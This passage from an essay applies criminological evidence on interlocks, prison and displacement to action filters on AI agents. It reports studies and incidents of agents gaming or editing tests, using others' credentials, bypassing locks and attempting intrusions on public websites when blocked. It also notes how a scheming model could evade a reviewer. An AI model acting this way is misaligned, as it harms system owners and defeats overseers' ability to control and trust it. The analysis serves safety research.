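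Whether interlocks appear to have a lasting effect also depends on the comparison. Newswise's *Ignition interlock devices help reduce DUI in short term* describes a study that followed drivers from before their arrest until after the interlock was removed. Drink-driving rose again after removal but stayed below its level before the arrest. Offenders with suspended licences ended up at a similar level, so the lasting improvement may not be due to the device. The arrest or the passage of time could account for it in both groups.

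The better evidence therefore supports a large effect while the device is in use and anything from no effect to a moderate one afterwards. The second Maryland trial is the strongest evidence that blocking can sometimes leave a lasting change, but it tested the device together with a restricted licence and earlier treatment, and its result was only just statistically significant.

### What failed starts predict

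Many drivers with an interlock gradually stop triggering it. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of 7,433 offenders in which 54 percent had at least one lockout in their first three months, but only 22 percent did in the last three months of a two-year term.

Studies by Paul Marques and colleagues suggest that these drivers had not become less inclined to drink and drive. The researchers took blood, hair and urine samples from about 300 Canadian offenders when the interlock was installed and again when it was removed, and measured substances that show how much a person has been drinking. Total drinking had not changed, and the logs in this and other research showed no large drop in driving. Voas interprets this to mean that the drivers had rearranged their drinking around their driving. According to Voas and colleagues,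 reoffending returned to its earlier level after the interlock was removed.

The attempt rate with the filter on can thus fall by more than half while the harm rate with the filter off stays about the same. A driver who knows that the car won't start has little reason to try, but that deterrent disappears when the device is removed.

Differences between drivers are more informative than the trend over time. Marques and colleagues found in several studies that people with more lockouts were more likely to reoffend after the device was removed. Voas describes the same pattern among 19,959 first-time offenders in Florida, grouped by their number of lockouts during six months with the device. In another Florida comparison, drivers who finished on time later reoffended at about 2 percent a year. Drivers whose terms the state had extended for repeated violations reoffended at about 4 percent a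 year, despite spending longer with the interlock.

A driver who is locked out may not have knowingly tried to drive drunk. Voas and colleagues count failed tests between seven and nine in the morning separately, because these mostly follow heavy drinking the night before, and the driver may feel sober by then. In their study of repeat offenders, a score based mainly on earlier convictions and sentence length predicted reoffending about five times as strongly as a score based on the interlock log. This comparison somewhat understates the log's predictive value, because they had chosen people with similar interlock records, which left less variation for the log to explain.

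### Treatment for drivers who keep trying

Since 2008 Florida has used the interlock's log to decide which drivers must get treatment for alcohol problems. Two lockouts within four hours count as one violation, and after three violations the state orders the driver into treatment, usually for eight to twelve weeks. The interlock stays in the car until the therapist certifies that the driver has completed the treatment.

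Voas and colleagues compared 640 repeat offenders whom the state had ordered into treatment with 806 others who had one or two violations and otherwise similar records. After the interlocks were removed, the treated group reoffended 32 percent less (confidence interval 9 to 49 percent). They estimate that treatment prevented about 41 arrests and cost roughly $300 per person.

The true effect of the treatment may be smaller than 32 percent, because two features of the study favour the treatment. The study covered only drivers who had finished their time on the interlock. Treated drivers had to satisfy a therapist to finish, so those who dropped out of treatment and lost their licence again were not counted, while the comparison group faced no such requirement. Fewer of the treated drivers also had three or more earlier drink-driving offences (45 percent, against 58 percent), which the researchers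 could correct for only statistically. However, the treated drivers had all committed a third violation, which should have made them the riskier group.

If the effect is real, the interlock stopped people from driving drunk and identified those who kept trying, while the treatment addressed the drinking.

### Electronic monitoring

An ankle bracelet that reports a person's location works largely through fear of being caught, since it makes detection more likely but does not physically stop any act. In many countries it is used instead of prison, so a study that compares the two measures the effect of avoiding prison as well as the effect of the bracelet.

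In the best-known study, *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2013), Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that about 13 percent of people who had worn an electronic bracelet in the province of Buenos Aires were later rearrested, compared with about 22 percent of those who had been in prison. The gap remained large when they relied on the largely random assignment of judges, some of whom ordered bracelets much more often than others. Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey (2016) found a smaller benefit in France, where replacing prison with monitoring reduced the five-year reconviction rate by six or seven percentage points.

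Neither study shows that wearing a bracelet improves anyone compared with being left alone. The monitored people kept their homes and families and stayed out of overcrowded prisons, so the gap may reflect harm that prison did to the others. Evidence on monitoring itself suggests that its effect is temporary. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* describes a seven-year American study in which fewer than 3 percent of electronically monitored drink-drivers reoffended during monitoring, but more did so after it ended.

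The effects of frequent testing with quick punishment may last longer. In the 24/7 Sobriety programme, people arrested for drink-driving take regular alcohol tests and are jailed briefly, almost immediately, if they fail. A study by Beau Kilmer and colleagues, described in Medical Xpress' *Innovative drunk driving program lowers risk of rearrest* (2020), found strong evidence of less criminal activity 12 months after the first arrest, "and perhaps longer". The programme punishes people for drinking but leaves them able to do it, whereas an interlock only blocks the attempt to drive after drinking.

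### Where the blocked offence goes

A blocked offence may reappear at another place or time, against another target, or by another method, which criminologists call displacement. If a device blocks B offences and a share d of them reappear elsewhere, the number it really prevents is

B × (1 − d)

The obvious way around an interlock is to drive another car. In a sample of New Mexico offenders that Voas describes, 1.9 percent were arrested for drink-driving in a car without the device. These made up 76 percent of all the arrests in the group, so only 0.6 percent of the offenders were arrested in their own interlocked car. In New South Wales, 199 of the 243 breaches that the authorities had recorded by April 2020 were for driving without the device installed, and only 9 were for using somebody else's breath.

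These figures indicate only partial displacement. If interlocks cut arrests by about 64 percent, as the reviews suggest, the New Mexico group would have had an arrest rate of about 6.9 percent without them. The device would then have prevented offences in the drivers' own cars equal to about 6.3 percentage points, of which at most 1.9 points reappeared in other cars. On this rough calculation, d is no more than about 30 percent, so most of the blocked trips did not happen in any car.

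Effects on a whole population are harder to establish. *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that American states requiring interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers had 26 percent fewer drivers over the limit in fatal crashes than states without such a law. Physical blocking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 40 percent of drinking drivers killed in crashes had an earlier drink-driving offence. Even if every such driver had an interlock, and it prevented 64 percent of their crashes, deaths among drinking drivers would fall by only 22 to 26 percent, and in practice most offenders never install one. The laws may also have deterred other drivers from drink-driving, or the states that passed them may have differed in other ways.

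Research on other crimes also finds that displacement is usually partial. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender. They found displacement in 26 percent of the cases where researchers had looked for it. In 27 percent, crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. But evaluators mostly look at neighbouring areas and similar crimes, so they could miss an offender who moves across town or takes up a very different crime.

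The effect of a block depends heavily on how many of the possible targets it covers. In the early 1960s West Germany required steering-column locks on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell and stayed lower. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) found that new cars' share of the cars taken in London fell from about a fifth in 1969 to about a twentieth in 1973. Thieves took older cars instead, and the total did not fall. The British locks protected the cars that had them, so anyone evaluating only those cars would have judged the locks a success.

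West Germany also reduced motorcycle theft, unintentionally, when it introduced on-the-spot fines in 1980 for riding without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was now conspicuous unless they happened to have a helmet. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott report that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts rose at first but ended lower than they began. Even if every additional car theft replaced a motorcycle theft, that would account for only about 6,000 of the 99,000 fewer motorcycle thefts.

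This could happen without anyone becoming more honest. Suppose someone stranded late at night values a ride home at 10 and puts the effort and risk of stealing a motorcycle at 6. Stealing it is worth 4 to them and walking is worth 0, so they steal it. The helmet law adds 5 to the risk, which makes the theft worth −1. A car would serve just as well, but learning to break into one would take effort they put at 12, so stealing a car is worth −2. They walk home, though they want the ride as much as before. Blocking one route reduces the total number of offences in this way when the alternatives take more effort and risk than the offence is worth to the person, or when the occasion passes before they can arrange one. A professional thief who can sell the motorcycle for 100 would still steal it, and would bring a helmet.

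## How far evidence about offenders applies to AI models

Each part of the evidence about offenders has a rough counterpart in an AI system. The prison or the interlock corresponds to the action filter, and the offending rate λ corresponds to how often the system would act harmfully without the filter. Release corresponds to removing the filter. Displacement corresponds to an agent reaching the same end through an action the filter doesn't catch.

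In Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar's model, an offender alternates between freedom and confinement, and prison prevents crime only during confinement. A filter checks every action, so the share of harm that remains is the share the filter misses. The rate λ, measured in crimes per year for a person, has to be measured per task or per action for an AI model, because the model does nothing between requests and may handle a million of them in a day.

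### What happens during the restraint

Unlike a prisoner, a model with fixed weights does not age, tire, become afraid or form ties between sessions. In Shinnar and Shinnar's full formula, the factor T/(S + T) accounts for criminal careers that end in prison. A model's "career" does not end by itself, so its length, T, is infinite and the factor is 1. The assumption that restraint does not change λ is therefore nearly exact for this kind of model, though it is only a starting point for people.

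Behaviour can still change within a session because the text in the model's context changes, even though its weights stay the same. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls this adaptation "without parameter learning". Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured this by giving seven models 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Telling the models they were under pressure made them discount the later payment 2.8 times as steeply in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as steeply when they had already answered the questions once. A model's responses to being blocked could also depend heavily on earlier events in the session. That influence ends with the session unless the agent keeps notes.

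Another difference is that thousands of copies of an AI model share one set of weights. Locking up one burglar doesn't change what other burglars are inclined to do, but they are different people, so a court can try to pick out the worst. A developer can't apply the Dutch approach of confining the most prolific offenders to copies with the same weights, although it could restrict the most dangerous tasks. The copies still don't all behave alike, because they meet different situations and language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model proposes something harmful in one session out of 10,000, most users will never see it, but a million sessions a day will produce about 100 such proposals.

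### Replaying the same situation

Criminologists have to rely on pardons, cut-offs and randomly assigned judges, but a researcher can run the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, with and without the filter.

Ozer and Nti did something similar with a warning instead of a filter. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass them all. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one. Each model attempted every task with and without a notice that a human auditor would review its changes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 of 60 with it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time in both conditions. No study of offenders can compare conditions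 this directly, though a replay can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Developers can also change a model's weights directly, whereas a rehabilitation programme has to work through a person's own learning and circumstances. After retraining the model, developers can replay the old situations to see what changed. Researchers on the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *ai crime* project draw a similar legal contrast. They compare AI agents to children, who may also act intentionally without being culpable, but point out that people can intervene in an AI agent's decision-making beforehand.

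A released prisoner is still the same person, but a company may replace a model with a more capable one before removing the filter. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that Anthropic reran situations in which its models had broken into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 did something harmful in roughly 80 percent of these reruns, and newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. If the newer models' attempts succeeded 2.7 times as often, they would still do as much damage. A rate measured on the old model doesn't predict how often the new one will attempt harm or how often it will succeed.

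### Theories of crime without feelings

Campedelli asks whether theories developed for people can explain harmful behaviour among AI agents. Social learning theory holds that people learn crime from those around them through imitation and reward. Agents can also imitate one another, but Campedelli points out that they have no guilt or empathy to counteract a reward, and that a behaviour could spread among them far faster. Campedelli also disputes the objection that existing theories are sufficient because models trained on human writing will behave like humans. Campedelli notes that companies increasingly train models on text written by other models, and gives a formal illustration of how behaviour could then drift away from the human pattern. Evidence about people would become a poorer guide as that happened.

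Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, are more optimistic about applying the economic theory of crime to AI. They discuss acts by AI systems that would be crimes if a person intended them, but for which no human is criminally responsible. The economic theory says that people offend when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Critics object that real offenders seldom calculate so carefully, but a machine built to maximize a numerical score would.

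In one example, a trading program can manipulate a market or trade honestly. Manipulation is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, and the chance of detection is 20 percent, so its expected value is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6. Honest trading is worth 2. A penalty of 100 for detected manipulation reduces the expected value of manipulating to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the program trades honestly.

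The program still assigns the same value to the proceeds of manipulation. If the probability of detection is p, manipulation is worth 10 − 102p, which exceeds 2 when p is below about 7.8 percent. If monitoring lapses, the program goes back to manipulating the market, much as a suspended sentence deters only while the threat lasts. Nerantzi and Sartor also describe a machine with a compliance module that overrides its calculations to rule out illegal options. The module is close to an action filter, and removing it would also lead back to manipulation.

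They acknowledge that machines of this kind are still rare, and current language models fit the theory poorly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose an office supplier under a regulation that required a certified one. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve, including Gemini 3 Flash, which dropped from 100 to 34 percent.

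A purely calculating agent would have bought the cheaper goods in both cases. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. The opposite failure occurred when the wording made certification optional but described a $7,200 fine as likely. Gemini 3 Flash then chose a certified supplier only 18 percent of the time, although the expected fine was well above the saving. Penalties that a model only reads about therefore don't reliably deter it.

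### Eighteen incidents

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared eleven families of criminological theory with AI incidents that developers, governments, victims and independent researchers had documented between February and September 2026. They call this a plausibility probe, a preliminary check of whether a theory suits a subject before a full test. They worked out what each theory would predict, coded 18 incidents independently of each other, and rated each theory as a fit, a partial fit or a breakdown. They also separated evidence that an agent did something from evidence about why, which was usually weaker.

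Theories about opportunity and control transferred better to AI agents than theories that depend on human feeling or attachment. In routine activity theory, crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. This fits an agent that finds a leaked password on a poorly monitored system, and it requires no assumptions about the agent's motives. Self-control theory transferred badly because it links crime to impulsiveness, and some of the agents pursued a single goal for 10 to 34 hours.

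Opportunity theories assume little about the offender, so few AI incidents could contradict them, and their good fit is only limited evidence that they apply to AI models. Routine activity theory also takes the supply of likely offenders as given, so it can help a developer decide where to put a filter but cannot predict whether the filter will change what the model attempts.

The incidents include sequences that resemble displacement. In one, a security service blocked an agent's download, and the agent fetched the same public file from another of the owner's servers. Human offenders often give up when the alternatives take too much effort, but trying another route may take an agent only seconds. Displacement could well be more complete among AI agents for this reason, though 18 incidents cannot show how often it happens.

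Lemieux and Abouzeid are explicit about such limits. Their sample includes only cases in which something went wrong and somebody disclosed it, with no comparable cases in which an agent behaved well. Only one source reported how many runs it had examined, and several incidents are not independent because they came from the same episode. The study cannot estimate how common such behaviour is or test what causes it. Simpler technical explanations, such as a badly designed reward or a misconfigured test, often account for the same events.

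### Blocked goals

Merton's strain theory, from 1938, is more directly relevant to what a blocked agent will do next. Merton argued that a society can press everyone to pursue a goal such as wealth while denying some people legitimate means of reaching it. Some of those people then "innovate", which means they keep the goal but use illegitimate means to reach it.

Lemieux and Abouzeid repeatedly found this sequence, in which an agent's ordinary route fails and it then turns to a forbidden one. They rate the theory only a partial fit because the record doesn't show that the tasks were truly impossible or that anything like human strain was involved. Testing it would require giving agents both blocked and feasible tasks under the same safeguards. They reject a later version of the theory, in which anger and frustration drive the offending, because nobody can establish that an agent has such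 feelings.

The programming tasks in Ozer and Nti's study provide part of the missing test. The original instructions told agents to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Under those instructions, the five models that cheated did so in 88 percent of the comparable attempts. Ozer and Nti then added guidance that the specification took priority and that agents should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. With that guidance, agents cheated in none of the 280 attempts.

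They read this as support for Merton, since the original instructions stressed the goal more than the rules. A simpler explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous and the models interpreted them badly. The evidence that pressure itself matters is weaker. In the preregistered analysis, neither pressure nor the auditor's notice had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. A later exploratory analysis of three models found that a history of failure and criticism raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent, while a threat of shutdown made no difference.

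Whatever the explanation, the model's weights were the same when the cheating rate was 88 percent and when it was zero. Deleting the added guidance would probably bring the cheating back, so good behaviour under one set of instructions is poor evidence of a lasting change.

### Whether "offender" implies intent

One objection to this work is that words such as "offender" and "crime" imply intent and blame. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept this and call the systems "deviant, not criminal". They define deviance as departure from a rule held by an identifiable party, such as the user, the developer or the owner of another computer. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they are reporting the text of its reasoning without making any claim about a mind. Campedelli similarly defines an AI system's agency by observable behavior, namely that it interacts, acts autonomously and adapts. Nerantzi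 and Sartor do attribute intent to some machines, but only in the limited sense of selecting one result as a means to another, and they deny that this makes a machine culpable.

These replies address the vocabulary, but a theory can still depend on feelings after its terms have changed. Calling fear of prison "sanction sensitivity", for example, does not make it a property of a language model. The incapacitation model avoids this problem because λ is only a rate of offending, with no assumption about why anyone offends.

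### Evidence and hypotheses

Criminology's lessons about measurement apply to AI models because they depend on logic and study design, not on human psychology. The interlock studies show that attempts can fall while a device is in place even though offending returns when it is removed, so we cannot conclude that a model's disposition has changed just because its filter logs few attempts. The research on prisons shows that a comparison can be badly misleading when the restrained and unrestrained groups differed from the start. Both problems can arise in a study of AI models, and the best protection against them is to replay the same situations without the filter.

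Findings about what changes people are only a source of hypotheses about AI models. If job training in Norway, the threat of having to serve an old sentence in Italy and the possible unlearning of a habit in Maryland worked, they did so through human learning, circumstances or fear. The sizes of those effects don't carry over to AI models, and neither do human rates of ageing or displacement. The Maryland result suggests that repeated blocking might weaken a tendency in a system that learns while it is blocked. Whether this happens in an AI model depends on what the training algorithm does with a blocked action, which we can't learn from studies of drivers or prisoners.

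## Filters on a deployed model whose weights no longer change

A deployed language model produces each action a from its weights θ and the text in its context c, so its policy is π_θ(a | c). Only training changes θ. When a filter blocks an action, it usually adds a refusal message r to the context, so the model's next action comes from π_θ(a | c + r). The next session starts with a fresh context and the same θ.

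Suppose that when an agent's upload fails, it tries to publish the report on a public site with probability 0.1. In 1,000 sessions where the upload fails, it will try about 100 times. If the filter blocks every attempt, the expected number in the next 1,000 such sessions is still 100. Blocking an attempt in one session also has no effect on other sessions running at the same time.

Blocking can still affect later behavior. The refusal message stays in the context for the rest of the session, an agent that keeps notes may carry that information into later sessions, and a developer may use the filter's logs to train a model.

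### What the agent reads after a refusal

Developers write the refusal message to influence what the agent does next. According to Anthropic, the message in Claude Code includes an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith and not to look for a way around the block. If the number of refused actions reaches a limit and there is no user to ask, the program shuts the agent down.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. When the reviewer refuses an action, OpenAI's *Auto-review* says, the agent is instructed to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and otherwise to stop and ask the user. The program interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can also overrule the reviewer and allow one retry of a refused action.

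Other designs produce very different behaviour from the same model. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may access. The operator chooses what happens after a refusal through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. In one mode, the agent asks the user for permission. In another, a language model identifies the missing permission and grants it, and the agent retries until the action succeeds.

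A refusal can also be ambiguous. A software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued with another approach. The developer could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the intended boundary. A refusal could mean "you may not read my password file," which leaves other ways of getting the password open, or "do nothing that requires my password," which rules them out. The paper recommends that permission systems let users specify which they mean.

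### Saved notes and logs

Text saved in an agent's memory can strongly affect its later actions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested what happens when someone withdraws a stored policy or instruction but the memory system keeps supplying it. In two vulnerable systems, agents acted on the withdrawn text in 81 percent of trials when their prompt contained no rule on the matter. In a different set of scenarios, where the prompt prohibited the action, agents still took it in 13 percent of trials. Removing withdrawn entries before the agent could read them reduced both figures to zero.

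The experiment did not involve notes about refusals, but such notes would probably work the same way. A note that the filter blocks public uploads could stop an agent from trying one next week, or prompt it to start with a route the filter doesn't cover. Deleting the note would undo either effect.

Agents can also spread a behaviour to each other through notes. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment at Anthropic in which one Claude agent declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave. Later agents that shared its notebook also declined, and staff didn't notice until three days later.

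Logs affect the model only if someone trains on them. Developers can also use examples of harmful attempts to improve the filter. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied successful attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, while the agent's dispositions stayed the same.

### What agents do when they are blocked

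Developers have published little about this. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. An automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

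Seven refusals are too few to estimate a rate, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all refusals. Anthropic says that Claude "usually" finds a safer way or asks the user. Neither Trębacz and colleagues nor Anthropic reports how often the agent tries to get around the refusal, although OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer.

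In controlled experiments reported in *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. For each type of fault, they defined the evidence that should convince an agent it needed outside help, such as a failed edit followed by a failed attempt to change the file's permissions. They then counted the agent's actions after it had seen that evidence.

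In every run, agents could end the run and report that they could not check their work. In half the runs, Chen and colleagues also gave them a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The weights were the same in both conditions.

| After the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck | Without the hand-off tool | With the hand-off tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
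| Continued to the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average number of further commands | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made at least one unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling the tests that the repair was supposed to pass. The models differed greatly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18 percent of runs without the hand-off tool and accounted for more than half of all the unsafe runs. Qwen3-Coder 30B, a smaller open model, used the tool in only about a fifth of the runs where it should have. In ten runs, the agent unnecessarily handed over a problem that would have disappeared if it had tried again.

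A broken environment blocked these agents, whereas an action filter refuses a particular action and may explain why. The rates could be quite different for a filter, but the experiment shows how much context can change a blocked agent's behaviour.

Lim and Neo (2026) used more natural situations in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model simulate the user and the computer from that point. In one scenario, the agent's own login failed, but a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model.

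In another scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the lock most often of the three models tested. When Lim and Neo added an explicit prohibition to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely stopped bypassing the lock, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued.

### Ordinary searches that turned into attempted intrusions

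Agents on the open internet have also turned to improper means when blocked. In September 2026, the research laboratory Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), an analysis of public records from a website-scanning service. It identified three occasions in May and June on which agents tried to exploit security weaknesses at public data providers: a university's digital library, a statistics service called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were apparently doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to these methods after normal access had failed.

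Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to link the Data USA and Australian cases to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They did not make that link for the university case. They saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but their records were incomplete.

A week later, Cable and colleagues, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), reported two more failed attempts. One targeted a US Department of Education site, where the agents seemed to be answering a question about school statistics from a published benchmark. The other targeted Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 recorded requests were attacks and the rest were ordinary queries. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

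Other sources suggest that some intrusions did succeed. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public government information. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found that agents had accessed staging environments, which are test versions of websites. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. Other developers' models may behave similarly. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October report that models from MiniMax, xAI and the GLM series tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, though it has not been established that any succeeded.

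Nobody outside the companies knows how many agents met the same obstacles and gave up, so these cases cannot show how often agents persist. They are also imperfect examples of a model with fixed weights. Lemieux and Abouzeid classify the first three as incidents during training, and Cable and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with the agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs but does not prove it.

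### Harmful disposition or determined task pursuit

A harmful attempt after a block has two main explanations. The system may have a standing disposition to cause harm, whether or not harm helps with its task. Or it may pursue its task so strongly that it turns to harmful means when the permitted ones fail. Trębacz and colleagues expect some attempts of the second kind, because developers optimize the main agent to complete tasks, which pressures it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

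An experiment could distinguish strong task pursuit from a disposition to cause harm by varying whether the permitted route works and whether the harmful action helps complete the task. For example, an agent that needs a report from a locked folder might find a colleague's password and also have the chance to delete the colleague's files. An agent that is only pursuing the task strongly would use the password only when its own access fails, and would leave the files alone. An agent disposed to cause harm would sometimes delete the files, even though this doesn't help with the task, or use the password when its own access works.

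Most of the available evidence favours task pursuit. In the runs that required outside help, every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck, and such requests became much rarer when it had an explicit way to hand over the problem. However, they looked only for unsafe requests that could finish the task or appear to finish it, so they could not have detected harm that served no purpose.

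An explicit prohibition instead tests whether the agent had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Such a misunderstanding could explain why two of Lim and Neo's models stopped bypassing the lock when told not to. It does not easily explain why Kimi K3 persisted. But Kimi K3 was still trying to make the edit the user wanted, so its persistence is not evidence that it wanted to do damage.

A filter doesn't remove a model's disposition to pursue its task with determination, just as it wouldn't remove a disposition to cause harm. The distinction between the two matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Giving an agent a permitted way to stop can prevent many attempts if the agent is trying to finish its task, but would do little if it takes opportunities for harm even when nothing is blocking it.

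### What the filter's log can show

A log of blocked attempts is easier to interpret when the weights are fixed, because the model's disposition does not change while the log accumulates. An investigator can combine thousands of sessions to see which tasks and obstacles lead to attempts.

The number of blocked actions can still mislead. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under a strict security policy and recorded at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 trials. Agents were refused network access in 500 trials, an average of 10.5 times per trial, and special system privileges in 283 trials, an average of 1.4 times per trial. Network refusals outnumbered privilege refusals by about 13 to 1, but they occurred in less than twice as many trials. Most of the difference came from agents trying again after the first refusal. Many of the blocked actions may also have been harmless, since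 the policy restricted ordinary operations.

A log also omits anything that never reaches the filter. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 720 of the 10,000 actions went to the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. They advise against treating the reviewer as protection against such scheming.

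An agent may learn about the filter from its instructions or from the first time it is blocked, and then make fewer attempts because it expects them to fail, much as drivers with interlocks seem to have done. Or the agent may switch to actions that the filter doesn't check. Either way, the log contains fewer attempts at blocked actions, but the model would behave as before in a session where it had no reason to expect a filter.

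Counting only the first attempt in each session removes the effect of earlier refusals, but not the effect of instructions that mention the filter. A replay without the filter should therefore also omit any mention of it. Even then, if 1,000 independent runs produced no harmful attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

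## What a learning system is taught when its actions are blocked in training

When a filter runs during training, a blocked action can change the model's weights. Whether it does, and in which direction, depends largely on which action the algorithm credits with the reward that follows.

### How reward changes a policy

The return, G, is the total reward from an action onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Policy-gradient algorithms, a large family of reinforcement learning methods, make an action more likely when a high return follows it.

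The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all actions. After the system acts, the algorithm adds G × (1 − p) to the chosen action's score, where p is the probability that action had. From every other action's score, it subtracts G times that action's own probability. In practice, it multiplies these changes by a small step size.

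Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions. Each starts with a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. The system takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The changes to the four scores are

[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]

Now suppose a mask forbids the third action. The other three each have a probability of 0.33, and the same reward for the first action gives

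[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

The mask replaces the forbidden action's score with a large negative constant before the softmax, so nothing the system does in this situation can change the original score.

If we add the second set of changes to the scores in full and remove the mask, the policy would choose the first action with a probability of 44 percent, the forbidden one with 23 percent, and the other two with 16 percent each. The forbidden action would be more probable than either of the other two permitted actions because the reward for the first action lowered their scores but did not change the forbidden action's score.

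With more training in the same direction, the scores might reach 5, −1, 1 and −1. The forbidden action's unmasked probability would then be only 1.8 percent, but it would still be about seven times as probable as either of the permitted alternatives. Its probability would have fallen because the rewarded action's score rose, although training had taught the system nothing about the forbidden action.

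### How shared parameters move a masked score

Huang and Ontañón's example stores each action's score as a separate number. A neural network instead computes the scores for every situation from the same parameters, so training in one situation also changes the scores in others.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse this with a simple model of a network's last layer. The network describes a situation s by a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and scores action a by combining them with that action's own weights:

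score of a in s = φ(s) · w_a

An agent might learn that deleting files is useful in a folder where the mask allows it. This changes w_a, which also changes the score for deleting files in a folder where the mask forbids it. If each folder's features form a vector of length 1 and the two vectors have an inner product of 0.8, raising the score by 1 in the first folder raises it by 0.8 in the second.

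Masking does little to make a network distinguish situations where an action is allowed from situations where it is forbidden. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the features of networks playing Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and found correlations of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 between the two kinds of situation. Because the mask already blocked the forbidden actions, training did not push the network to represent the difference. A tendency learned where an action is allowed will therefore probably carry over to situations where it is forbidden. The network's score for an action can change even if the mask forbids that action everywhere, because training on other actions changes the features used to compute the score.

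The same coupling works in the opposite direction when there is no mask. In Craftax, going down a staircase is possible only at a staircase, and choosing it anywhere else wastes a turn. Training lowers its score in all the places where it fails, and the decrease spreads to staircases the agent has not yet reached. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the action's probability there is at most

e^(−K) / n

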